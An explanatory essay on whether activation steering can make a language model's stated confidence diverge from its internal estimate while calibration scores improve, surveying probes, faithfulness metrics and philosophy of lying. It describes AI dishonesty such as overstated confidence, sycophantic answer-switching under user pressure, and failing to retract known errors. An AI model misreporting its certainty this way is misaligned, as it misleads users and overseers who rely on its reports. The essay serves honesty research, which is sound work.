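# Can activation steering make a language model less honest while it looks better calibrated?

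## Honesty, calibration and activation steering

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a program adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations, which can make the text more formal, more cautious or more confident. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used steering to try to improve calibration, which is how closely the confidence a model states matches how often it is right. The usual calibration scores are computed only from the stated confidence and whether each answer was correct. They do not take into account the model's internal estimate of whether it is right, so a score can improve while the model's stated confidence moves away from that estimate.

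Suppose someone asks a model for the 29th largest city in England. In twenty runs, it names Bournemouth nine times and various other towns in the other eleven, so in a fairly concrete sense it is unsure. Without steering, it writes "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". With a suitable steering vector added, it writes "Bournemouth". *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses these two replies to show how one claim can be expressed with different amounts of doubt. The answer is the same, but a reader of the second reply will think the model is much surer. Steering can also make a model hedge when it names the same city every time.

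Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, measured how far steering can shift a model's stated confidence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and asked it only to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could answer. The ratings averaged 48.1 without steering. Strong steering towards confidence raised the average to 87.7, and equally strong steering the other way lowered it to 17.8. The model did not answer any questions while being steered, so its accuracy played no part in the change. At most one of the three averages can match any internal estimate the model had before steering.

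### How steering works

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B) and passes that vector through a stack of layers (32 in the same model). Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token position is an activation. The activation at layer 24 on the last word of the question differs from the one at layer 24 on the first word of the answer, so researchers have to choose which activations to read and which to alter.

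Making a steering vector takes two sets of examples that contrast in the property of interest. Researchers record the activation *h* at the same layer and position for every example, average within each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{x \in L} h(x)$$

Here *H* holds examples in which the model stated high confidence and *L* examples in which it stated low confidence. Whatever the two sets have in common roughly cancels, and the remainder points from "unsure" to "sure". Applying the vector is one addition at each chosen position:

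$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength, and whoever runs the model picks it. A positive α pushes towards confidence, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model as it was. (Ji and colleagues subtract the other way round, uncertain minus certain, so in their work a positive α produces more hedging, meaning more phrases like "possibly" or "I am not sure".)

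The steering method leaves several choices open, including how strongly to push. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) contrasted the 25 trials with the highest stated confidence ("Almost certain") with the 25 lowest ("No chance"). They scaled the vector to 3% of the length of the residual stream and multiplied it by 2 or 5, so the push was 6% or 15% of that length. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes the same scaling with multiples between 0.5 and 2, and measures how often the model declined to answer. Miao and Ungar rescale their vector to the average length of an activation at the layer. By their formula, an α of 0.75 gives a push three quarters of that length, which is much stronger than in the other two papers.

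For honesty, the choice of examples is the more important one. Miao and Ungar put each question to the model under 11 framings, most of them with an added note that nudged it towards some level of confidence. Within each question they then subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75. What the model knows about a question presumably stays put across the framings, so this vector should pick out sounding sure as opposed to being sure. (The paper lists prompt framing among the things the design controls for. That seems wrong, since the framing is exactly what varies within a question.)

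Kumaran and colleagues contrast different trials, so their vector may also reflect whatever else separates easy questions from hard ones, including real uncertainty. A vector labeled "confidence" might change the model's words, its internal estimate, or some of both, and the subtraction alone does not show which. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) addresses this ambiguity in a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. It builds one vector from the confidence the model states and another from the confidence implied by its token probabilities, then splits them into shared and unshared parts.

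### Four properties that come apart

A statement is truthful when it matches the world. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give this a formal version for an AI agent that answers questions about some variable *Y*, such as whether the sun was shining. The answer *y* is truthful exactly when *Y* = *y*. Their definition of honesty replaces the world with the agent's own model of it. An answer is honest when no other answer has a higher probability given what the agent believes and has observed:

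$$\Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

Friedl and colleagues use an AI weather reporter as their running example. If its wind gauge jams and it has no way of knowing, reporting "no wind" on a windy day is honest but untruthful. They also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and well enough placed to guess right. This partly justifies using the two words interchangeably, but it offers little help with questions at the edge of what a model knows.

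Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so you can't check a single answer for it. Under the definition in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), answers given with a confidence of 0.45 should be correct 45% of the time. "A calibrated statement" is shorthand for a statement from a group whose confidence levels match how often its answers are correct.

Faithfulness compares each claim with the model's own internal confidence in that claim. The standard formula comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* For a response *R* to a question *Q*, with *A(R)* the set of claims in the response,

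$$\text{faithfulness}(R; Q) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A(R)|}\sum_{A \in A(R)} \left|\,\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\,\right|$$

The first term, decisiveness, is the probability a reader would give the claim based only on how the response words it. The second is internal confidence, which Yona and colleagues estimate by asking the question another 20 times and subtracting from 1 the share of those answers that contradict the claim. In their example, a reply states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and adds, with an "I think" and an "I'm not sure", that he was born in 1961. To use made-up numbers, if a reader gives the first claim 1.0 and the second 0.5, those are their decisiveness scores. If none of the 20 extra answers contradicts the first claim and two contradict the second, the confidences are 1.0 and 0.9. The gaps are then 0 and 0.4, their mean is 0.2, and the faithfulness of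 the reply is 0.8. Here the reply loses points for hedging too much, but a gap of the same size from hedging too little would lower the score equally.

Both terms are estimates, and the first is less reliable than the formula suggests. In the studies Ulmer and colleagues collect, people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. In practice, a second language model, the judge, interprets the hedges. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) rewrote 300 answers with standard hedges and compared the judge's scores with how people rate the same hedges. The correlation was 0.67 with their own scoring prompt and only 0.21 with the 2024 set-up. A small difference in faithfulness between two models may therefore come more from the judge than from the models themselves.

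The table uses invented figures to illustrate how a model can have one of these properties without the other. Its calibration error is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

| Internal confidence | Share correct | Stated confidence | ECE | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.3 on the rest | 90% and 30% | 60% every time | 0 | 0.70 |
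| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.3 on the rest | 90% and 30% | 90% and 30% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 on every question | 70% | 95% every time | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 on every question | 70% | 70% every time | 0 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the model attaches "60% sure" to an answer in which its internal confidence is 0.3. That statement is calibrated but not honest. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a constant confidence of 0.6 to show that perfectly calibrated confidence can be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The constant also misstates the model's internal confidence on every question.

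The third row shows the opposite case. The model says 95% because its internal confidence is 0.95, but it is wrong 30% of the time. Its statements are honest but not calibrated, and Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes". If someone steers this model to say 70%, its calibration error drops from 0.25 to zero, but its faithfulness also drops, from 1 to 0.75. The numbers in the table are invented, but Liu and colleagues found that methods which calibrate a model to its accuracy can lower its faithfulness.

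The second row shows that this conflict is limited. When internal confidence is well calibrated, faithful statements are calibrated too, so the two aims do not compete. They conflict when the model is internally over- or underconfident, and even then the conflict depends on what counts as internal confidence. For example, a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property off activations) might give 0.7 where repeated sampling gives 0.95, in which case the last row is faithful by only one of the two measures.

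### Dishonesty about a degree of belief

Friedl and colleagues define honesty in terms of an agent's best guess, so their definition doesn't cover how certain the agent is. An agent that is 51% sure of an answer and one that is 99% sure are both honest if they give that answer. Under this definition, a steering vector that changes only a model's stated confidence could never make it dishonest. The natural extension is to require that the confidence a model states for *y* equal the probability it gives to *y*. Honesty then means saying what one believes, with the certainty one has, whether or not the belief is true. Yona, Geva and Matias describe faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty on much the same grounds.

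Philosophers of language have studied the human version of this problem for some time. *Lying more or less* sets out the traditional definition of lying, in which a speaker makes a statement they believe to be false, addresses it to someone, and intends to deceive that person. This definition treats belief as all or nothing. Marsili's *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* gives a counterexample in which Kermit tells Elmo that there are chocolate cookies in the jar while giving this a probability of 0.25. Kermit does not fully believe the claim is false, so the traditional definition does not count it as a lie, which seems wrong.

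In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili distinguishes the speaker's degree of belief from the degree of belief the sentence expresses. An assertion is insincere when the two differ significantly, but a flat assertion is a lie only if the speaker is more confident that the claim is false than that it is true. A politician who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, and privately thinks it 75% likely, says something inaccurate and perhaps misleading but does not lie. At 40%, the same sentence is a lie. In *Gradual Lies*, Jung (2026) drops the threshold and defines the degree of lying as the degree of assertion minus the degree of belief, so the politician at 75% would be lying slightly. Jung's quantity is almost exactly the term inside the faithfulness formula, except that the formula takes its absolute value.

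The faithfulness score uses the absolute gap between a speaker's confidence and the confidence their words express, so it doesn't distinguish overstatement from understatement. If a speaker thinks a claim is 75% likely, saying "certainly" (100%) and saying "perhaps" (taken here as 50%) both leave a gap of 0.25 and get the same score. Marsili calls it naive to treat the two as equally insincere. Understatement usually passes for prudence, while "certainly" commits the speaker more strongly to the claim, so breaking that commitment is worse. "Perhaps" can even weaken a claim into a supposition, and on Marsili's account an insincere supposition can mislead but cannot be a lie. If a steering study reports only the average absolute gap, readers can't tell whether the vector made the model overstate or understate its confidence.

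In the earlier example, the model named Bournemouth in nine runs out of twenty, which gives an internal confidence of 0.45. Suppose it named no other town more often. The steered reply, "Bournemouth", is then honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because it is the model's best guess. It is insincere by Marsili's threshold, because the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the claim being false. The unsteered reply, "Maybe Bournemouth", is acceptable under both definitions, so they disagree only when the vector removes the hedge.

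When a model answers 88 to a question about how sure it is, the number is a claim about the model itself. Marsili suggests that when speakers use talk of certainty literally, to describe their own state, the ordinary rule for flat assertions should apply. The rating would then be insincere only if the model held a different view of its own confidence. It is unclear whether the model has any such view apart from the number it produces. If it does, and the vector shifts that view too, the steered model seems more like someone mistaken about their own mind than like a liar. Marsili explicitly sets aside cases of that kind of mistake. Whether or not the model has such a view, its rating still differs from its behaviour over repeated runs.

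### Misreporting without meaning to mislead

"Less honest" can mean that a speaker's report differs from what the speaker believes, or that the speaker intends the listener to believe something false. In people the two usually occur together, which is probably why we use one word for both.

Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, finds growing agreement among philosophers that most lies are deceptive but that lying does not require an intention to deceive. On this view, sincerity is a relation between the speaker's words and the speaker's mind. By contrast, *Selfless assertions*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Lying*, defends a link between lying and deception. It considers speakers who, for reasons unrelated to evidence, do not believe a claim but assert it because they know the evidence strongly supports it. The chapter argues that this differs importantly from lying, and that only accounts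 which tie lying to deception can explain why.

The overconfident model under steering, in the last row of the table, is fairly similar to the selfless speaker. It states 70% because it has been right 70% of the time. This differs from the model's own confidence, but it is a better estimate, so nobody is worse informed about the answer. One difference is that the selfless speaker knows the evidence and defers to it, whereas here someone else checked the model's track record and set α accordingly.

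That difference also explains how a steered model can misreport without intending to mislead. Intending to mislead requires at least some grasp of what the reader will conclude, and choosing words with that in mind. Adding αv to an activation involves neither. The simplest kind of steering adds the same vector whether a claim is true or false, and whoever is reading it. However, if the high-confidence examples included cases where the model was bluffing, the vector could encode some of that bluffing, and knowing the recipe isn't enough to rule this out. Readers couldn't tell the difference, since, as Ulmer and colleagues point out, they can assess a model's response but not the communicative intent behind it.

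One objection is that the dishonesty then belongs to the operator, just as we would blame a person who bent the needle of a pressure gauge and not the gauge. Marsili's account of assertion gives this some support. On that account, to assert something is to take responsibility for its truth, and the operator, who chose α and published the output, is a better candidate for that than the model. The objection seems right about blame, at least for an operator who knows the internal estimate is 0.45 and publishes the flat reply anyway.

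The objection is weaker when an operator steers in good faith because the calibration score went up. That operator may never have looked at an internal estimate. No one means to mislead, but the model's stated confidence still differs from its internal estimate. The objection also applies to more than steering, because developers choose the training that shapes how sure a model sounds.

Researchers can measure how far a model's statements depart from its internal confidence more easily with steering than with training, because setting α to zero restores the original model. They can then compare the gap with and without the vector. The original model is a poor standard of honesty, though. Yona, Aharoni and Geva gave five GPT and Gemini models a plain instruction to answer and found that they replied decisively however unsure they were. On a version of the faithfulness score that weights all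 levels of internal confidence equally, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, while a model that always answers decisively scores 0.5.

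## Reading a model's belief from its activations

To show that steering moved a model's words away from its internal estimate, a researcher needs a way to measure that estimate. Repeated sampling is one way, but it takes many runs and uses only what the model writes. A probe uses the model's activations and needs only one run. Many papers call a probe's output the model's belief, but whether that description is accurate depends largely on what the probe learned to predict.

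### Training a probe

Researchers train a probe on examples with known labels. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which uses probes to measure what models believe, follows a typical method. It uses 1,600 short statements, half of them true, about cities, general facts, number comparisons and Spanish-English translations. The model reads each statement, and the researchers record the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole statement, for every layer at least 40% of the way through the model.

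The next step is to fit a direction *w*, which is a vector as long as the activation, and an offset *b*. In logistic regression, a common choice, the probe's output for an activation *h* is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The dot product measures how far the activation lies along *w*, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. A simpler method sets *w* to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Steering vectors are produced by the same kind of subtraction, so one vector can serve for both reading and steering.

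Last, the researchers score the probe on new data, usually by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher output than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. New data are essential because in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, *w* has 4,096 adjustable numbers, enough to separate 1,600 statements almost perfectly even with random labels. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* keeps a probe if it reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on its own training statements, which is therefore a weak filter. The paper also trains a probe on three of the four topics and scores it on the fourth, which is a much more informative check.

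A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) held back a fifth of its statements for testing and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model. Logistic regression did better than a small neural network, so a more flexible probe isn't necessarily a better one.

### Truth, correctness and spread

The probe just described predicts whether a statement is true, using statements from a dataset that the model only reads. A correctness probe works on the model's own answers, which the researchers have marked right or wrong. Both kinds of probe need someone who knows the facts to label the statements or answers.

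Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe that doesn't need the facts, because it predicts how much the model's repeated answers vary. For each question they sampled ten answers and put two answers in the same group when each implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. With $p_k$ the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

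$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have an entropy of 2.30. If five of the ten name Bournemouth and the other five each name a different town, the entropy is about 1.50. Kossen and colleagues split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, then fitted a logistic regression to predict a question's group from a single activation, taken either just before the answer or at its end. These probes generalized to new tasks better than correctness probes did, but sampling ten answers detected errors more reliably.

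None of these targets is the model's belief. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten runs. A perfect truth probe gives "The capital of Australia is Sydney" a score near 0, and a perfect correctness probe does the same for the model's answer. But if the model believes anything here, it believes that Sydney is the capital. The entropy probe gets this case right, since the answers don't vary. It fails on a request like "Name a politician born in New York City", where a model can give ten different answers and be sure of every one. Entropy is also measured per question, so it is the same for an answer the model gives half the time and for one it gives once in ten.

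### What a correctness probe may be reading

Labels for right and wrong answers tend to correlate with other properties of the questions. If a dataset mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training ended, a "correctness" probe can succeed by detecting the year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong, so that the year no longer predicts correctness. It also trains a second classifier on features of the question alone, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. Only the probe's improvement over this classifier counts as evidence about the model's internal state. According to the paper, most probing studies omit this control.

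What looks like a belief signal may also reflect how famous the person in the question is. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted wrong answers by whether they came from a strong association with that person. For example, "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is wrong, but the model strongly associates Obama with Chicago. They tested for such an association by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. In Llama-3-8B, existing detection methods separated errors with a strong association from correct answers with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without one.

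Of the model's answers about the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, 94% were unlinked errors and 5% were correct, while 52% of its answers about the most-viewed people were correct. A probe that had learned only whether the model knows much about a person would therefore score well on average, but it would fail on confident errors about famous people, the errors readers are most likely to trust.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether correctness probes track an answer's correctness or the model's own judgement of it. Four models answered maths and film questions, and each then judged its own answers. Lu kept only the confident judgements. A probe that tracks correctness should score right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu built probes in one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them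 on these misjudged answers in the other. All eight probes ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87.

Lu then separated the two influences. With μ the average activation for each combination of right or wrong and the model's yes or no,

$$w_{\text{judged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{\text{right,yes}} - \mu_{\text{right,no}}) + (\mu_{\text{wrong,yes}} - \mu_{\text{wrong,no}})\big]$$

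$$w_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{\text{right,yes}} - \mu_{\text{wrong,yes}}) + (\mu_{\text{right,no}} - \mu_{\text{wrong,no}})\big]$$

Adding the two directions gives the difference between endorsed right answers and rejected wrong ones, which is the contrast most training data contain. In every test across subjects, the judgement direction ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones more often than guessing would (0.57 to 0.93), while the correctness direction ranked right answers above wrong ones less often than guessing would (0.17 to 0.44). Lu's models have at most 14 billion parameters, and the conflicts come from a selected set of questions, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary probe goes wrong.

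A probe that matches the model's verdict even when that verdict is factually wrong is closer to what a study of honesty needs. But the model also states its verdict, and a probe that predicts what the model is about to say is a poor independent check on it. Lu acknowledges that the signal may reflect commitment to an answer as much as any monitoring of whether the answer is right.

Instructions can cause the same problem. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fitted only on cases where the model follows instructions cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, even though the truth can still be read from the activations.

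### How general are truth directions?

If a model had one direction for truth, a probe trained on geography would also work on logic and fiction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: true by definition, factual, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also tested two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question, asked it again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred another answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. For "expectation-inverted" lies, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie.

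Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement also worked on the other four, but nearly all of them failed on the two kinds of lie, scoring about 0.55. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below guessing. This may be because its training labels reversed literal truth, so a probe that had partly learned literal truth would label ordinary statements the wrong way round. It is also debatable whether a true statement made under the prompt used for those lies is a lie.

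A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that failure to transfer doesn't prove there is no general one. They also found that the usual way of comparing directions can mislead. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. Weighting by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, raised this to 98%:

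$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

The activations hardly vary in most of their 8,192 dimensions, and differences between two directions in those dimensions hide their agreement in the others. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that the two directions are unrelated.

Chat training shifts these directions. Probes trained on four of the statement types (leaving out ethics) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. A probe's accuracy on plain facts is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy when a user pressures a chat model.

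A direction that is good for detecting truth can also be bad for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along various directions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the model makes little use of the general direction, even though that direction detects truth most widely.

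### When a model takes back its answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but, when asked in a separate conversation where Clinton was born, name somewhere else. Yang and Jia collected such wrong answers, put each one back after its question, and let the model continue writing to see whether it would retract the answer. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of them. On a second set of questions, which gave a parent's name and asked for the celebrity child, it retracted 15%. Two other models of similar size retracted at most 13% on either set.

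When a model gives a wrong answer, it may believe the answer as it writes, or it may register the error and not correct it, which would be much closer to dishonesty. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained probes on the activation right after the answer, using 2,400 question-answer pairs from other datasets, half of them correct. On the models' own answers, the probes were poor at separating right from wrong but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. Yang and Jia call what the probes measure a momentary belief. On their account, the model doesn't take back a wrong answer because it believes the answer at that moment, whatever it would say when asked separately.

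They then made a steering vector from the same 2,400 pairs and applied it only at the last token of the answer. Steering Llama towards "incorrect" raised the share of wrong answers it took back from 26% to 93%, and steering it towards "correct" cut the share to 0.7%. The result is more convincing because the data used to make the vector contained no retractions. But half the test answers were right, and steering towards "incorrect" made the model take back about 87% of those too, so it did not make the model better at finding its mistakes.

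Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama stopped right after 74% of its answers. When steered towards "incorrect", it almost never stopped, and often added a detail such as the person's birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect the conflict. To test whether this explained the whole effect, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer to make the model continue. It then took back 57% of its wrong answers without steering, 97% when steered towards "incorrect" and 32% when steered the other way.

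They also copied pieces of the steered run into an unsteered one. Copying how strongly the model attends to the answer left the share at 59%, while copying the content that attention passes on (the "value vectors") brought it to 98%. So the steering vector seems to change the information the model carries forward about its answer, as well as the next word.

The results of a test on arithmetic problems are less clear. Yang and Jia took 188 solutions that Llama had got wrong and steered the model near the first error in each. Steering towards "incorrect" led to the right final answer in 38% of cases, but steering towards "correct" also did in 18%. Some of the gain must therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

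Fine-tuning had an effect that steering did not. After Yang and Jia trained Llama to say whether its answers were correct, it retracted 85% of the wrong ones, and 78% of its retractions were justified. Without retraining, the original probes separated right from wrong answers better than they had before fine-tuning. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe still predicted retraction better than correctness, but less strongly than in the small models.

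Standard measures of uncertainty, including the spread of repeated answers, predicted retraction barely better than chance (AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53). Yang and Jia explain this by distinguishing between believing an answer is wrong and being unsure of it. The questions may also be partly responsible, because many have several right answers, which makes variation weak evidence of doubt. Either way, the probe and repeated sampling gave different results for the same answers.

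Models also sometimes fail to use facts they get right in isolation, and this can be seen without a probe. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choose between two candidates and separately answer direct questions about the facts that decide the choice. One Claude set-up got both facts right on 76% of the items and still chose wrongly on 19% of those. The model's separate answers and a probe's reading of its activations at a given moment could each count as what the model believes, and steering towards "incorrect" can make the two agree or disagree.

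### A probe that follows the answer the model keeps

The problem gets worse in conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a correctness probe on models' first answers to trivia questions, froze it, and applied it again after the user replied. The user asked again, agreed, or called the answer wrong and offered either a false alternative or the correct answer. Tran also tracked the model's stated confidence, the likelihood of the answer's tokens, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The table shows the average change for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions. The model's accuracy before the user's reply was about 0.59.

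| User's reply | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0.57 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 0.57 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Offers a false answer | 0.45 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Offers the correct answer | 0.85 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user simply asked again, the probe's output rose by 0.38 on answers that were wrong and stayed wrong. It rose by 0.64 when the model switched to the correct answer, and fell when a user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran interprets this as the probe tracking the answer the model keeps, whether or not that answer is true. After a user pushed a false answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness dropped from 0.85 to 0.65. In the same exchange, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38,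 although stated confidence remained about 0.3 below accuracy.

The rise on persistent errors appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset that Tran tested, but that count overstates the evidence. The probe had been trained on those questions and perfectly separated correct from incorrect first answers, so the scores for wrong answers started near zero and had little room to fall. On questions not used in training, the effect held for Qwen2.5-7B (0.32) and Llama-3-8B (0.20 after asking again), but not for the other four models.

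People also grow surer of what they repeat, so the probe's reading could still reflect belief. If it does, errors with a high reading should be harder to correct. Tran tested this on three other models by giving them the right answer, and the probe did not predict which errors survived. Tran calls the reading a "persistence readout" rather than a belief.

### When a reading may count as belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a probe can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* means that the reading mostly matches the truth on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to. *Coherence* means that the reading stays consistent when a claim is reworded and across logically related claims, so a high score for a claim goes with a low score for its negation. An earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell failed the coherence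 condition. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

*Uniformity* requires the same decoding to work across subjects, and *use* requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Yang and Jia's steering is good evidence of use, at least for retractions. Ying and colleagues' general direction does well on uniformity, but steering along it made the model slightly worse, so a representation may meet one condition without meeting the other.

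Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions need three additions. A probe should outperform a classifier given only the question. Researchers should also test the probe where the model is confidently wrong, because a belief probe should match the model's answer there, while a truth probe should match the correct one. Finally, the probe has to work in the format where researchers apply it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained its probe on plain text and checked it on chat-formatted statements before relying on it, but acknowledges that the probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

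Even if a probe passed all these tests, some philosophers would not call what it finds a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a state can store information without being a belief, because a belief is the kind of state that counts as mistaken when it is false. By contrast, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes a behavioural view, on which a model believes whatever it consistently answers. On that view, a model can't consistently say what it doesn't believe, so no probe could detect it doing so. Herrmann and Levinstein set a standard between these two, requiring a state that functions as a belief in the model and helps us predict what the model will do.

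The objection I find hardest to answer on the evidence is one that Herrmann and Levinstein raise themselves.

Labels have to come from settled facts, where the true statements are also the ones that are widely accepted or easy to check online. More data of the same kind won't separate these properties. Requiring coherence won't either, since "most Westerners believe it" follows nearly the same logic as "it is true". Lu's and Tran's results add endorsement and persistence to the properties that a probe could track instead of truth, and both have turned up in real probes. Steering can't easily rule them out, because changing a model's readiness to stand by an answer would also change which answers it takes back. If a probe tracks that readiness, a test of honesty under steering could mislead, because a vector that makes the model sound surer may also raise the probe's output. The model's words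 and its "belief" will then seem to agree even if nothing else it believes has changed.

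## How a model arrives at the confidence it states

When steering makes a model sound surer, a probe's output may also rise or may stay the same, depending on where the stated confidence comes from. A model could work out a rating when someone asks for one, or it could look up an estimate it had already made. In the second case, a steering vector might change the estimate itself or only how the model reports it.

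### An estimate stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests these two possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, after which the model wrote the label. The activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at the line break can't reflect the later request for a rating. If altering that activation changes the rating, the model had probably begun to evaluate its answer before it reached the request.

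The researchers added their confidence vector at one position and one layer at a time.

| Where they steered | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | None |
| First token of the answer | None |
| Last token of the answer | Clear |
| Line break after the answer | Strong, peaking at layers 21–25 |
| Token after the line break | None |
| Earlier colon, in the rating instructions | None |
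| Final colon, just before the rating | Strong, peaking at layers 30–35 |

Steering one token after the line break had no effect on the confidence rating, so the effect at the line break is unlikely to be a general disturbance. Steering at the colon before the answer, where the model picks the first word of its answer, also had no effect. If the rating only reported how probable the answer's tokens were, steering there should have changed it. Steering the last token of the answer did change the rating, but the researchers set that result aside because the token is part of the answer, so steering it could change the content as well as the confidence.

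Steering can push a model into states it would never reach on its own, so the researchers also used patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. They took questions on which the model had been confident and replaced the activations at every answer token with an average over 100 other trials. The model's confidence rating fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activation at one position at a time. Restoring it at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence, with the largest recovery at layer 25. Restoring it at the final colon recovered nearly all of the confidence, but only from about layer 30 onward. Restoring it at the token after the line break had no effect.

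In another test, they copied the line break's activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised the rating, and swaps between questions with similar confidence moved it less. This is the best evidence that the line break's activation holds information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

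To trace how the estimate reaches the final colon, the researchers cut attention links in a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Attention links let one token take in information from another. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting it off from a control token, while cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, and did so at earlier layers. The estimate therefore seems to form at the line break and then pass to the colon.

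Each of these cuts left most ratings unchanged, though. With the longer prompt, cutting the link between the line break and the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information can pass through the hundred or more tokens in between. The researchers call storage the dominant route but not the only one, which is about as strong a claim as these numbers support.

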